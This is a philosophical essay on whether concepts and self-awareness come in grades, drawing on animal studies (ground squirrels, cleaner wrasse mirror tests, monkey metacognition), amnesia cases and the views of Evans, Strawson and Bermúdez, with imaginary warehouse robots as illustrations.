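- **An individual tied to a property.** California ground squirrel pups that have never met a snake flag their tails at one, approach it cautiously and jump back, much as adults do. Perhaps they can't think of a snake without thinking of it as dangerous.
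- **A property tied to an individual.** A fur seal pup recognises its mother by her distinctive call. Perhaps it can't think of that call as coming from anyone else, though it can think of its mother as asleep or eating.
- **An individual tied to a range of properties.** Baboons seem to register a caller's rank and family automatically. They keep track of changes in rank, but perhaps they can't think of another baboon as having no rank at all.

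The squirrels can still learn about snakes. For instance, they recognise that a warm snake is more dangerous than a cold one, and they confront a rattlesnake more boldly near their own burrow. On Danón's hypothesis, a squirrel can think that a snake is warm as long as it also thinks that the snake is dangerous. So the snake's row could be full, and counting cells would miss the limitation. She also explains that "dangerous snake" needn't be a single unstructured representation, because squirrels treat hawks and dogs as dangerous too, so the idea of danger is probably part of other thoughts. She calls such thoughts semi-structured, and doesn't mind if others speak of proto-concepts.

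Danón admits that the evidence is weak. As far as anyone knows, squirrels always treat snakes as dangerous, but that doesn't show that they can't do otherwise. She proposes testing whether they stay afraid when they see other animals playing with harmless snakes, but knows of no study that has tried it. The evidence from seal pups has the same weakness. An animal with signature calls need not be so rigid, since bottlenose dolphins copy one another's whistles and sometimes answer when they hear their own.

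These limitations may affect only a few concepts. A squirrel that can't separate snakes from danger might still recombine everything else it knows about predators, so its failure with snakes wouldn't show that predators are a domain in which its thought isn't general. To establish a domain boundary, one would need to find many concepts that fail to recombine at the same place. Danón mentions a different source of failure that could produce this pattern, in which an animal has several systems of representation but no way to integrate them.

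### Minds made of modules

Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2010 that massively modular minds can't satisfy the generality constraint. In such a mind, even reasoning is done by modules, such as those for choosing mates, detecting predators and catching cheats. He treats the constraint as a requirement that a mind be built so that its concepts can combine whatever they are about.

Weiskopf, in *The architecture of higher thought*, gives the example of a cat called Sophie. Someone who can think that Sophie is a cat, and that cats are prohibited in the building, can think that Sophie is prohibited in the building. The first thought belongs to biology and the second applies a social rule, so a module limited to either living things or rules can't combine them. A further system that accepts concepts from every module could, but it would not be specialised, so the mind would not be entirely modular. Without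 such a system, some combinations would be impossible. Weiskopf examined the proposals of Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers and concluded that neither explains free recombination without giving up real modularity.

Language is an obvious candidate for the further system that connects separate domains. Hurley suggests that it does this in humans, and Carruthers has given the language faculty a similar role. But a language faculty that can combine concepts from any domain looks like the unspecialised system that the modular theory was meant to avoid.

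Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, rejects Weiskopf's starting point. He reads Evans as explaining when we may attribute beliefs to a creature, not how its representations must combine. He suggests that a jay that remembers where it hid its food may count as believing that there is food at that place, without ever joining its representations of the food and the place into a structured thought. Perhaps that is right about belief, but it doesn't establish that a modular mind has conceptual representations, because the jay in this example doesn't combine the representations it has.

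Weiskopf's argument is compatible with a lot of generality, because it concerns combinations across modules, and a module might allow every combination of the concepts inside it. He also says that the properties that make thought conceptual, including free recombination, come in degrees. A gradualist can therefore accept his argument and draw the milder conclusion that a modular mind's concepts are general within each module but not across modules.

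### What makes something a domain

Fodor pointed out in 1983 that we have to be able to identify domains independently of mental faculties, since otherwise we can't ask whether a faculty crosses from one domain to another. Without an independent way to identify domains, we could also credit any creature with perfect generality by defining its domain as whatever it gets right. For example, if a monkey made transitive inferences only about rank and about the fruit on one small group of fig trees, we could call rank and those trees its domain and say that its reasoning is completely general within it.

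It is hard to say where a domain begins and ends. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Khalidi quotes, asked whether the relevant domain is literature, German literature, modern German literature, or modern German literature in the original. In *Making sense of domain specificity*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) take a domain to be the subject matter at which a psychological mechanism is directed. They deny that the world comes already divided into domains. Cows, shoelaces, exoplanets and musical instruments aren't a domain for us, because our minds don't treat them as a single kind of thing, but they would be for a mind that did.

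Their account has content, because a mechanism for thinking about tools could still make mistakes about some tools. But it is difficult to apply to an unfamiliar mind, since we would first have to identify the mechanism. Often the main evidence of a creature's mechanisms is what it succeeds and fails at.

Evolution offers an independent standard for what counts as a domain. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, brains, and evolution*, define a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of related ones. Khalidi similarly compares the inputs a capacity evolved to handle with those it can actually handle. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They use these calls for leopards they have never met before, but not for new kinds of danger, so the capacity is limited to the kinds of danger it evolved to handle. Khalidi adds that a capacity is domain-specific only if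 it could in principle apply elsewhere. A list of capital cities doesn't generalise to anything, so there is little point in calling it domain-specific.

Khalidi counts only innate capacities as domain-specific, which excludes too much for anyone interested in learned abilities. Margolis and Laurence, by contrast, include expertise in chess. A trained network also has no evolutionary history. One could use its training history instead, but a language model's training text covers almost every subject, so this would distinguish few domains.

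A better criterion keeps the demand for independence and drops the appeal to evolution. Something is a domain for the purpose of testing a thinker if it meets these conditions:

1. Its cases have something in common besides the thinker's success with them, such as a subject, a source of information or a purpose.
2. It includes cases that nobody has yet tried, so that the thinker could turn out to fail inside it.
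3. The ability in question would also make sense outside it.

Rank-and-those-fig-trees fails the first condition. Social rank meets all three, and so does competition for food, which Hurley discusses in chimpanzees. In one experiment, chimpanzees followed a helper's advice about which box held food even after they had watched someone switch the boxes in the helper's absence. In others, low-ranking chimpanzees more often went for food that a dominant rival had not seen anyone hide or move. Hurley speculates that chimpanzees may consider what others have seen when they compete but not when they cooperate. They may instead have learnt a simpler rule about whether the rival was present. Either way, the proposed boundary predicts how chimpanzees will behave in new competitive and cooperative tasks, so experiments could prove it wrong.

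The first condition might exclude a real domain in a mind very unlike ours, because we might not see what its cases have in common. A researcher who suspected this could identify the unfamiliar grouping in one set of results and check whether it predicted a new set. Researchers also have to choose how broad a domain to measure. A monkey could have complete generality about rank but much less about social life as a whole, so a generality score means little without a description of the domain.

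By this criterion, Aguilera Dreyse's invented bee has two domains, because recognising flowers and navigating are different tasks regardless of which colours the bee can think about in each. Drawing a separate table for each task is therefore legitimate, but it doesn't show whether "yellow" is the same representation in both.

### One restricted concept or several unconnected ones

Suppose that a bee can think that a flower is yellow and that the hive is yellow, but not that a predator is yellow. It might have one concept of yellow that can't combine with its representations of predators, or it might have two unconnected representations, one for yellow flowers and one for yellow hives. In a table of the bee's possible thoughts, an observer who used the word "yellow" for both would fill in the same cells either way. But if the bee has two representations, the table should have a column for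 each, because the bee only seems to think the same thing about flowers and hives when the observer uses one word for both.

The two bees should respond differently to learning. An experimenter could train each bee, using only flowers, to treat a greenish shade as yellow, and then test whether it also treats a hive of that shade as yellow. A bee with one concept of yellow should do so, while a bee with separate concepts for flowers and hives should respond to the hive as it did before training. Teaching the bees a fact about yellow flowers, such as that they contain no nectar, would be a worse test, because even a bee with one concept would have no reason to apply that fact to a hive.

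The rats went through something like this test when they learnt that sugar made them ill. If approach and lever pressing had relied on one shared record of how good sugar was, they should have declined together. Hurley concludes that the two behaviours seem to draw on different stores of knowledge. The rats may still have had a single representation of sugar, with two separate records of its value. An animal can use the same representation of an individual or a substance in two tasks while drawing on different knowledge about it in each.

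Neither result would be conclusive. Learning might fail to spread because the bee had too little practice, or because the experimenter's hive was unfamiliar. It might also spread between two separate representations, if some link copied every change from one to the other. To distinguish such a link from a single concept, a researcher would have to intervene on the representation itself and see which tasks the intervention affected. This is seldom possible in an animal, but researchers can change a neural network's activations directly.

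## Kinds and grades of self-awareness in animals and people

Self-awareness can be partial in several ways. Two creatures differ in grade when one has more of an ability that both have. They differ in kind when they have different abilities, such as sensing where one's limbs are and knowing one's rank in a group. An ability may also work in one domain but not another, as in someone who could tell when her eyesight was misleading her but never when her memory was. Researchers have reported partial self-awareness in many animals and in people, but a single result often fits more than one of these descriptions.

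### Self-awareness in perception and action

When a person turns her head to the right, a stationary object in front of her shifts left in her visual field. She expects this, so she sees the object as still. If it stays in the same place in her visual field while she turns, she sees it as moving. Hurley uses the term "perspectival self-consciousness" for this ability to keep track of how perception depends on action and action on perception. An animal that has it must use some information about itself, since otherwise it couldn't tell a change it had caused from a change in the world.

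Hurley says it doesn't follow that the animal has a general concept of itself. It may be able to use the information only in particular contexts, and may be unable to generalise from itself to others. A monkey could allow perfectly for its own movements while leaping between trees, and still be unable to think that another monkey's view changes when that monkey leaps. Allowing for its own movements differs in kind from having a general concept of itself, because getting better at allowing for its head movements brings an animal no closer to thinking that it is old or low-ranking.

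A frog may not have the unified perspective that Hurley describes. The philosopher David DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, describes a 1973 experiment in which surgical rewiring of a frog's brain reversed left and right when the frog detected prey. The frog could still tell left from right when it walked around obstacles. It seems to have had a separate record for each task of where things were relative to its body. In a healthy frog the two records would agree, so observation alone couldn't show that they were separate. The evidence for this domain limit is unusually direct because the experimenter changed the representation itself. DeGrazia takes the result as some evidence that frogs lack integrated self-awareness, though he acknowledges that it is only one experiment.

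Some actions may require more than perspectival self-consciousness. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if animals solve practical problems by individual innovation, they are likely to be self-conscious. His examples are birds that bend wire into hooks, as the New Caledonian crow did. Such a bird has to represent a hooked wire that doesn't yet exist and combine this representation with its goal. If natural selection or social learning had combined the two, we could explain the behaviour without assuming that the bird represents itself. But when the bird combines them, Hegarty thinks the best explanation includes a nonconceptual self-representation. Its role is like that of "I" in explaining what people do, as in the story of Oedipus.

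One could object that the crow has to represent the wire, the hook and the bucket, but not who will bend the wire. Her plan could leave her out, as the walker's view of the wall may leave out the walker. A better test would make an animal choose between making a tool itself and leaving the job to a companion, because the animal would then have to distinguish itself from the companion in its plan. If Hegarty is right, innovative animals have a further kind of self-awareness, though it might be useful to them only when they are working out what to do.

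### Bodily, social and introspective self-awareness

In *Self-awareness in animals* (2009), DeGrazia distinguishes bodily, social and introspective self-awareness. He calls bodily self-awareness the most primitive type and suggests that most or all sentient animals have it. His later chapter adds a fourth type, narrative identity.

| Kind | What the creature is aware of | Where DeGrazia finds it |
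|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Its body as its own, as the source of certain feelings and as something it can control | At least reptiles, birds and mammals, and possibly some insects |
| Social | Its position in its relationships with others | Many mammals and perhaps some birds |
| Introspective | Its own mental states, such as being unsure | Monkeys, apes and dolphins, and probably many other animals |
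| Narrative | Its life as something like a story, with memories, relationships and plans | Humans from about the age of three or four, and possibly great apes and cetaceans |

An infant begins to acquire bodily self-awareness when she discovers that touching her foot produces a feeling in both her hand and her foot, while touching a plastic block produces one only in her hand. Social self-awareness involves other individuals. A vervet monkey that knows who outranks whom, and where it ranks itself, seems to apply one relation to itself and to others, which would put it closer to having a self-concept than an animal that only feels where its limbs are. But a monkey could also track its own rank through a habit of giving way to certain individuals, without using the representation of dominance that it applies to other monkeys.

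DeGrazia argues that bodily self-awareness ordinarily brings some introspective awareness with it, because a creature that is aware of itself as a distinct being with feelings will usually be aware of having them. This doesn't seem to follow, since a lizard could feel pain in its leg and protect the leg as part of its own body without representing itself as being in pain. DeGrazia also argues that conscious memories would be useless to an animal that didn't recognise them as memories. But in his example of a dog that runs outside to fetch a bone, the memory could guide the dog even if the dog didn't recognise it as a memory.

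Experiments with monkeys provide better evidence of introspective awareness. David Smith and colleagues trained monkeys to answer questions about visual patterns by moving a joystick. A correct answer earned a food pellet, and a wrong one brought a delay, which the monkeys hated. They could also pass, which earned nothing but took them straight to the next question. They often passed on difficult trials, as if they knew they were unsure.

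The monkeys might instead have learnt to pass when they saw certain patterns, or passed by default when they couldn't settle on an answer. The first explanation became less plausible in 2007, when Nate Kornell and colleagues found that monkeys that had learnt to pass in one perceptual task could immediately do so in other perceptual tasks and in memory tasks. The second is harder to exclude, because an undecided monkey could pass in any task without representing itself as undecided. These experiments also don't show that a monkey can think of another monkey as unsure. So the monkeys have a self-representation they can use across at least two domains, but perhaps for only one purpose.

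### The mirror test and de Waal's gradualism

Since 1970, researchers have often treated self-awareness as something a species either has or lacks. That year, the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees, after some time with a mirror, would touch a mark on their bodies that they could see only in the mirror, while rhesus macaques did not. In *Self-Recognition in Animals* (2020), Gallup and Anderson still maintained that only humans and some great apes had shown convincing evidence of recognising themselves.

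In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) objects that this puts very different animals into one category. A robin may repeatedly attack its reflection in a window, whereas some monkeys that fail the mark test can use a mirror to find hidden objects. Brown capuchin monkeys also distinguish their reflections from strangers. In one experiment, females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. Both sexes did this from their first exposure to the mirror, so they probably didn't learn the difference during the experiment.

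Some monkeys come closer still to recognizing themselves in a mirror with help. Rhesus macaques ignore a mark that they can only see, but macaques with surgical implants on their heads used a mirror to groom around them. De Waal suggests that seeing and feeling something at the same time helps monkeys connect the reflection with their own bodies. He proposes that self-awareness develops in layers, like an onion, with great apes at the highest level and no species at zero, since even a monkey needs to know whether a branch will bear its weight.

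De Waal is right that the mark test divides animals too sharply, but his levels don't all measure the same thing. A monkey that judges well whether a branch will hold it represents its own weight, and a chimpanzee that inspects its teeth in a pair of sunglasses, as de Waal has often seen, connects an image with its body. One animal could be better at the first and another at the second, and his levels don't give us a way to rank them. It does make sense to speak of grades in the understanding of mirrors, which seems to range from permanent confusion, through using the mirror as a tool, to exploring one's own body with it.

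### Cleaner fish

In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave mirrors to ten cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites and mucus off larger fish. Seven fought their reflections at first, but the fighting faded within a week, during which they began to behave oddly in front of the glass, for example by swimming upside down. The researchers then injected a small brown mark, designed to look like a parasite, under the skin of eight fish. Four had the mark on the side of the head, where the results were hard to interpret because fish scrape their faces anyway. The other four had it on the throat, where they could see it only in the mirror.

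Three of those four scraped their throats against the rock or the bottom of the tank, 37 times in all. None did so when the mark was transparent or the mirror was covered. Kohda and colleagues concluded that the fish had passed the test but declined to infer self-awareness, suggesting only that the fish perceived the reflection as part of their own bodies.

In *This tiny fish can recognize itself in a mirror*, Buehler (2019) reports another explanation from Gallup, that the fish might have taken the reflection for another fish and scraped their throats to alert it to a parasite. Kohda replied that this didn't explain why the fish checked the mirror again after scraping. De Waal pointed out that the injected mark was probably irritating, so the fish, like the macaques with implants, might have needed to feel the mark as well as see it. He also thought that one stereotyped movement was weak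 evidence of self-exploration.

In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tried to answer these objections by testing new fish.

| Condition | Number of fish | Throat scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Brown mark, with mirror | 14 | All 14 |
| Brown mark, without mirror | The same 14 | None |
| Blue or green mark, with mirror | 6 of the 14 | None |
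| Brown mark injected deeper, with and without mirror | 6 others | At similar rates in both cases |
| Brown mark, first ever exposure to a mirror | 9 others | 5 of 9, and less often |
| Brown mark, facing another marked fish through glass | 6 that had already passed | None |

Fish given the deeper mark, which probably does hurt or itch, scrape whether or not there is a mirror. This makes it unlikely that the ordinary mark was painful, but the fish could still have felt it faintly and needed the mirror to act on the feeling. The comparison with marked partners is more informative. Those fish had both the sensation of a mark in their own throats and the sight of a brown spot on another fish, but they didn't scrape. They did not see an image that moved when they moved, which suggests that the match between their own movements and the image mattered.

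Success depended on what the mark looked like. The six fish that ignored blue and green marks all scraped when they had a brown one, and with the blue and green marks they didn't spend extra time showing their throats to the mirror. This could mean that the fish recognise themselves only where parasites are concerned, which would be a domain limit, or that they recognise themselves but have no interest in a blue spot. Even chimpanzees, which are far more curious, soon lose interest in their marks, and only about 40 per cent of the 97 tested have passed. To distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of ability, researchers could teach cleaner fish that blue spots on clients are food, and then test whether they scrape off blue spots of their own.

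That experiment would also provide evidence about recombination. Cleaner fish look for parasites on other fish, known as their clients. If a cleaner fish sees a brown spot in the mirror and represents itself as having a parasite, it is applying to itself a property it normally applies to clients. If it has only learnt or inherited a routine of scraping itself when a spot moves as it does, it may not be using the same representation. Teaching the fish something new about spots on its clients would show whether it applies what it learnt to spots on itself.

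Kohda's group has since reported that the fish use what they learn from mirrors in other ways. According to *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, fish that had passed the mark test were less aggressive towards photographs of their own faces, but not towards photographs of strangers. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, concluded that such fish form a mental image of their own bodies. These findings weaken the suggestion that the fish have a single reflex for brown spots. But they concern only the fish's appearance, so they don't show that it can represent itself in other respects.

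Most recently, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one. The researchers argue that self-recognition could not occur so quickly unless the fish were already self-aware, and they reject both the view that only great apes are self-aware and de Waal's gradualism. This conclusion is much bolder than those the group drew in 2019 and 2022. In 2022, the group accepted that a similar result could count either for or against self-recognition.

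The fish's speed is less decisive than Sogawa and colleagues believe. A fish that already feels its own movements could learn within an hour that an image moves in step with them, and it would need only bodily self-awareness to start. One species' rapid success also could not show that self-awareness has no grades. Reiss (2026) remains cautious about the fish, and *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* lists the cleaner wrasse as having shown self-recognition only "to some extent". Her own evidence is also mixed, since two of four whales directed behaviour at their own bodies in front of the mirror, and one of those two passed one of a series of mark tests.

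### People who know themselves in some respects

People provide clearer evidence that one kind of self-awareness can exist without another, because they can describe what they know. Kohda and colleagues mention that certain brain injuries prevent adults from recognising themselves in mirrors but leave them able to understand what others think. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they can pass a standard test of understanding others' false beliefs. So mirror self-recognition can develop first without the understanding of other minds continuing to depend on it. This difference in kind counts against arranging all self-awareness in a single order.

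Psychologists have also asked whether people who judge their own performance accurately in one task do so in others. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question and then rates her confidence. Someone with good self-judgement is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Researchers have to control for how well she does the task, because right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart when the task is easy.

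In 2018 Marion Rouault, Stephen Fleming and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments on how accurately people judge their own performance. People who judged themselves accurately in tasks using one sense tended to do so in tasks using another, but the researchers found no such correlation between perception and memory tasks. They cautioned that the experiments might have been too small to detect one. In 2020 Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues gave about 180 people four tasks, including tests of perception and memory, and found that people who judged themselves accurately in one task tended to do so in the others.

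The larger study makes a sharp boundary between perception and memory less likely. But even if there were no correlation between how well people judge the two, everyone might still be fairly good at judging both. It would mean only that someone who was better than other people at judging her eyesight was no more likely to be better than them at judging her memory. These experiments show a difference of grade, which may vary somewhat from one domain to another. They don't show a gap in what people can think about themselves, since anyone who can wonder whether she has misread a sign can also wonder whether she has misremembered a name.

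The psychologist Stanley Klein studied patients who had lost memories of their own lives. One was a student who, after a head injury, temporarily forgot her recent past, including her first months at college. During her amnesia she rated how well personality traits described her, and she gave much the same ratings after her memories returned. Her ratings fitted what she was like at college better than what she had been like at school. She evidently knew how she had changed without remembering the events of that time.

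Another of Klein's patients had severe and lasting amnesia after a cardiac arrest. His ratings of his own personality agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, so he had kept this knowledge about himself, but he could no longer describe her personality accurately.

Both patients show that knowing what one is like differs in kind from remembering what one has done. If narrative identity depends on a detailed set of memories, as DeGrazia proposes, a person can lose much of it and still know a lot about herself. Neither case shows that the patient had lost the ability to think certain thoughts. The man no longer knew whether his daughter was stubborn, but he could presumably understand the question and apply "stubborn" to her as readily as to himself. An animal that gives no sign of knowing something about itself might be able to form the thought without knowing whether it is true, or might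 be unable to form the thought at all, and it cannot tell us which.

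## The argument from partial generality to partial self-awareness

If a creature could have some thoughts about itself but be unable to form others, there would be a short argument that self-awareness comes in grades:

1. A self-representation is conceptual in a domain if its owner can recombine it freely there.
2. An owner may be able to do this in one domain and not in another.
3. The relevant kind of self-awareness consists in conceptual self-representation.
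4. So self-awareness comes in grades, which match how far a self-representation is conceptual.

Two imaginary warehouse robots show what partial generality could look like. Each keeps track of itself and a dozen others, and we suppose for the sake of argument that they have thoughts.

| Property | Robot A can think it of | Robot B can think it of |
|---|---|---|
| Is low on charge | Itself and others | Itself and others |
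| Is blocking the aisle | Itself and others | Itself and others |
| Has an out-of-date map | Others only | Itself and others |
| Is uncertain of the route | Others only | Itself only |

Robot A understands all four properties but can apply only two of them to itself, so its self row has gaps. Robot B has a full self row but a gap in its uncertainty column, which an observer who looked only at the self row would miss.

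### Whether recombination is enough

Camp would add stimulus-independence to the first premise, but self-representations raise a further problem. Suppose each robot has a number, and Robot A is robot 7 but doesn't know it. Robot A might combine its representation of robot 7 with every property it understands, and so have a fully general concept of the thing it in fact is. But it would have no more self-awareness than Oedipus had when he thought about the slayer of Laius.

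Evans's account of first-person thought supplies what is missing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, my belief that a weasel is about to attack me disposes me to act in a way that the same belief about Smith does not, unless I also believe that I am Smith. First-person thought is similarly linked to certain kinds of information. If I have a headache, I am disposed to think "I have a headache" without working out whose headache it is. Evans calls a thought that a is F identification-dependent if it rests on two others, that b is F and that a is b. If a robot reads in a log that robot 7 is low on charge, and knows that it is robot 7, its thought "I am low on charge" is identification-dependent. A robot that goes straight from its battery sensor to that thought, and from the thought to the charger, does not need to identify itself as robot 7.

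So the first premise should require that the self-representation has some direct links to information and action, but not that every thought about oneself uses them. People learn their blood group from a laboratory, for example. This is no problem for Evans, because someone who conceives of herself as one object among others can think about herself in ways that don't depend on any special source.

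More information doesn't always help, either. Evans held that an "I"-thought may fail to refer to anyone if the information behind it comes from several individuals, as when a thinker's introspective information comes from one person and her bodily experience from another. If a crossed radio signal gave Robot A its neighbour's position while its battery reading remained its own, it could then fill the cells for both charge and position, but by Evans's reasoning it might no longer be clear that its "I" refers to anything.

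In *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, Quilty-Dunn (2020) raises the opposite objection, that a thinker can have a concept without being able to recombine it. He imagines someone with a tiny working memory who has the concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth. Whenever this person tries to use the concept in a thought about Seabiscuit's second-youngest offspring, they run out of memory and can't complete the thought. A memory chip would solve the problem without teaching them anything about horses, so they seem to have lacked memory, not the concept. Healthy minds could have similar limits by design. Quilty-Dunn even suggests that having a concept might just be storing a symbol.

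This affects the second premise but not the first, which is only that recombination is enough for a concept. Robot A may have a full concept of itself, but its architecture may stop it from combining that concept with "has an out-of-date map". Its self-representation would then be conceptual in every domain but usable only in some. The argument can accommodate this, because self-awareness is partly a capacity to use a self-representation, and a built-in limit on use limits that capacity. But the robot would then have a greater or lesser ability to use its concept, rather than having the concept itself to a greater or lesser degree.

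### Evans on knowing which thing one is

Evans has a more radical objection to the second premise. He held that to think of yourself as "I", you must grasp that you are one object among many in an objective world. This involves knowing what it would be for any given person or thing in that world to be you. If we apply this requirement to Robot A, its gaps begin to look impossible:

- Robot A knows what it would be for any given robot to have an out-of-date map.
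- If it has "I"-thoughts at all, it knows what it would be for any given robot to be itself.
- So it knows what it would be for it, itself, to have an out-of-date map.

But Robot A cannot think that its own map is out of date. It knows what it is for a map to be out of date, since it can think this of any other robot. Evans would therefore conclude that it doesn't know what it would be for a given robot to be itself, and that it has no "I"-thoughts. On this view, a partly filled self row contains no thoughts about oneself as oneself, so it does not amount to partial self-awareness.

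One could reply that Robot A has both pieces of knowledge but can't combine them, as in Quilty-Dunn's example. It would then still have "I"-thoughts, but its concept of itself would be complete, and only its use of that concept would be partial.

A system might also know only partly which thing it is. Suppose Robot A can always work out which body on the warehouse floor is its own, but has no idea what would make one of the robots' maps its own. It knows what it is for a body to be itself, but not what it is for the user of a map to be itself. That would explain why the gaps in its understanding coincide with a domain boundary.

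Evans could answer that the robot in the aisle and the user of the map are the same thing, so anyone who really knows what it is for that thing to be herself knows it under both descriptions. This is plausible for an ideal thinker. But *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* describes a popular reading of Evans on which wholly objective concepts are an ideal that people rarely if ever reach. A thinker who only approximates this ideal could come closer to it in some domains than in others.

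José Luis Bermúdez's recent account of how we understand "I" gives this some support. *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (Bermúdez 2026) adopts the part of Evans's account that concerns location. On this view, understanding a particular use of "I" means exercising a practical ability to place oneself on a mental map of the world, by connecting the layout as seen from here with a layout seen from nowhere in particular. Practical abilities are often patchy. For example, a hiker may be able to find herself on a map that shows roads but not on one that shows only contour lines.

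The objection also depends on Evans's idea of a fundamental level of thought, at which a thinker thinks of an object in terms of what distinguishes it from everything else. Sainsbury (2025) argues that this idea is flawed. Without it, there is less reason to think that having "I"-thoughts requires knowing what it would be for each thing in the world to be oneself.

Evans's argument is still a challenge for anyone who believes in partial self-concepts. If Robot A's gaps were scattered at random, the best explanation might well be that it has no idea which thing it is and has merely learnt some useful responses. The case for a partial self-concept is much stronger when the gaps follow from a limitation we can identify.

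### Strawson and the robot that is uncertain alone

Robot B has the opposite limitation. It can think that it is uncertain of the route, but not that any other robot is. An animal could be in a similar position, since Hurley allows that animals may use information about themselves without being able to generalise to others.

P. F. Strawson's principle that we can ascribe states of consciousness to ourselves only if we can ascribe them to others seems to rule this out. He used it against the Cartesian view that a self is a pure mind. Latta's *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis* quotes a summary of the argument, which says that ascribing experiences to others requires identifying other subjects, and that we can't identify them if all we know of them is that they have experiences. So a thinker who ascribes experiences to herself must be able to identify others in some further way,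 which Strawson thought meant identifying them as persons with bodies.

Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, doubts some of Strawson's main arguments. But Robot B's case is problematic even if the argument against Descartes fails. As far as Robot B can tell, nothing else could be uncertain, so the "I" in "I am uncertain" has nothing to contrast with. The robot could register "uncertainty!" instead and behave exactly the same, much as we say "it is raining" without attributing the rain to anyone. Similarly, a fuel gauge carries information about one particular car without representing which car it is.

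Robot B is unlike a gauge in one respect, because it also uses "I" in other thoughts. Suppose it thinks that it is uncertain and that it is blocking the aisle. If it can conclude that *something* blocking the aisle is uncertain, then it can think of uncertainty as belonging to an unspecified individual, and it is hard to see why it couldn't also think of another robot as uncertain. If it can't, then "uncertain" isn't combining with "I" in the way that "blocking the aisle" does, and the comparison with a gauge seems right after all. Something might specifically prevent Robot B from thinking of others as uncertain, but without evidence of that, we should not credit it with the concept of uncertainty.

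The limitation would also have practical consequences. Bermúdez argues that when one person says "I" and another replies "you", they can express the same thought. Part of his argument is that this explains how we learn about people from what they tell us about themselves. If another robot announces that it is uncertain of the route, Robot B can't form the thought "you are uncertain", so it can neither believe the announcement nor contradict it.

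So we shouldn't count Robot B's self row as complete. A self-concept combines with properties that its owner can also attribute to others, so by that definition "I am uncertain" doesn't count towards one, although the state behind it may still be accurate and useful. The rest of the row can still count. Strawson's principle gives us no reason to doubt that Robot B can think that it is low on charge, since it can think the same of every other robot.

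### Bermúdez on self-awareness without concepts

In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), Bermúdez argued that some self-consciousness is nonconceptual. If he is right, the third premise is false unless we restrict it.

The *Review of The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* states the paradox as a conflict between two claims. The first is that we have to explain the ability to use words like "I" in terms of the ability to think first-person thoughts. The second is that we can explain the ability to think a certain kind of thought only by explaining the ability to express it in language. Together, the claims make the explanation circular. For example, a child learning that "I" refers to whoever produces the word can apply this rule to her own speech only if she knows that she herself produced the word, and that is already a first-person thought. De Sá Pereira traces the problem to Fichte,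 who complained that if self-consciousness comes from reflecting on oneself, the person reflecting must already know that it is herself she is reflecting on.

Bermúdez's solution is that some first-person states don't depend on language or concepts. He draws on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that we perceive ourselves whenever we perceive our surroundings. When someone walks forward, the scene appears to stream outward from the point she is heading for. Unlike other objects, her hands and feet never shrink below a certain size in her visual field, and when she moves, her nose shifts faster relative to the background than anything else in view. Her sense of where her limbs are also provides information that, in ordinary life, can't be about anyone else.

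An animal might be extremely sensitive to such information and unable to recombine any of it. If that sensitivity is self-awareness, the animal has a lot of self-awareness and no generality, so less generality need not mean less self-awareness. Bermúdez's 2024 encyclopedia entry also says that this approach allows for degrees of self-consciousness. So he is sympathetic to something like the argument's conclusion, but on his account a creature could become more self-conscious by becoming sensitive to a new source of information about itself, without being able to combine concepts in any new way.

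Kristina Musholt accepts nonconceptual representation but denies that it includes representation of the self. In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, Musholt (2015) says that Bermúdez looks for states with three characteristics of first-person thought: they refer to the self non-accidentally, bear immediately on action, and are immune to a kind of mistake that Wittgenstein described. After an accident, I might feel pain, see a broken arm beside me and take it for mine when it is my neighbour's. But if I have a toothache, I can't be right that someone has it and wrong about whose it is.

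Musholt replies that immunity makes sense only where a subject is represented, because only then can we ask whether it might be the wrong one. In her view, when I see a tree, my experience represents the tree and not me. I always see from my own perspective, so representing myself as well would be a needless burden. Information about me is implicit in the experience, and I make it explicit by applying a concept of myself. She admits she has no fully convincing argument that the alternative is impossible, and in a discussion below the article she agrees that self-consciousness probably comes in degrees of sophistication.

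De Sá Pereira argues against nonconceptual self-consciousness with a dilemma. If there is overwhelming evidence that an animal represents itself, we should credit it with a primitive self-concept. If there isn't, we should suppose that its experience has a gap where the self would be, as in "the predator is coming towards x", which is true or false of whichever animal has the experience. In either case, the animal has no nonconceptual representation of itself.

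Peacocke thinks there is such a middle level. Suppose that one of an animal's states represents a pond as being to its left, and another represents the animal as running straight ahead. To combine these, the animal has to register that the one with the pond to its left is the one that is running. Peacocke takes this as a reason to posit a nonconceptual self-representation that brings the information together. De Sá Pereira's dilemma looks weaker if generality can be limited to a domain. An animal that could combine information about its position and its movement, but couldn't combine either with information about its rank or its past, would have a self-representation that recombines in a single domain, though not a self-concept by Evans's standard.

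Part of the dispute is about the word "conceptual". De Sá Pereira points out that Bermúdez ties concepts to language, so anything a creature without language represents counts as nonconceptual. But some of those representations may recombine, and any that do are conceptual in the sense that matters for the argument.

The safest repair is to limit the third premise to *conceptual* self-awareness. This makes the premise true more or less by definition, so the conclusion is interesting only if conceptual self-awareness makes a difference to the system that has it, which it seems to. Suppose Robot A learns that every map issued before Tuesday is out of date, and its own map dates from Monday. It can work out which of the other robots need a new map, but it can't work out that it needs one too, however good its sensors are.

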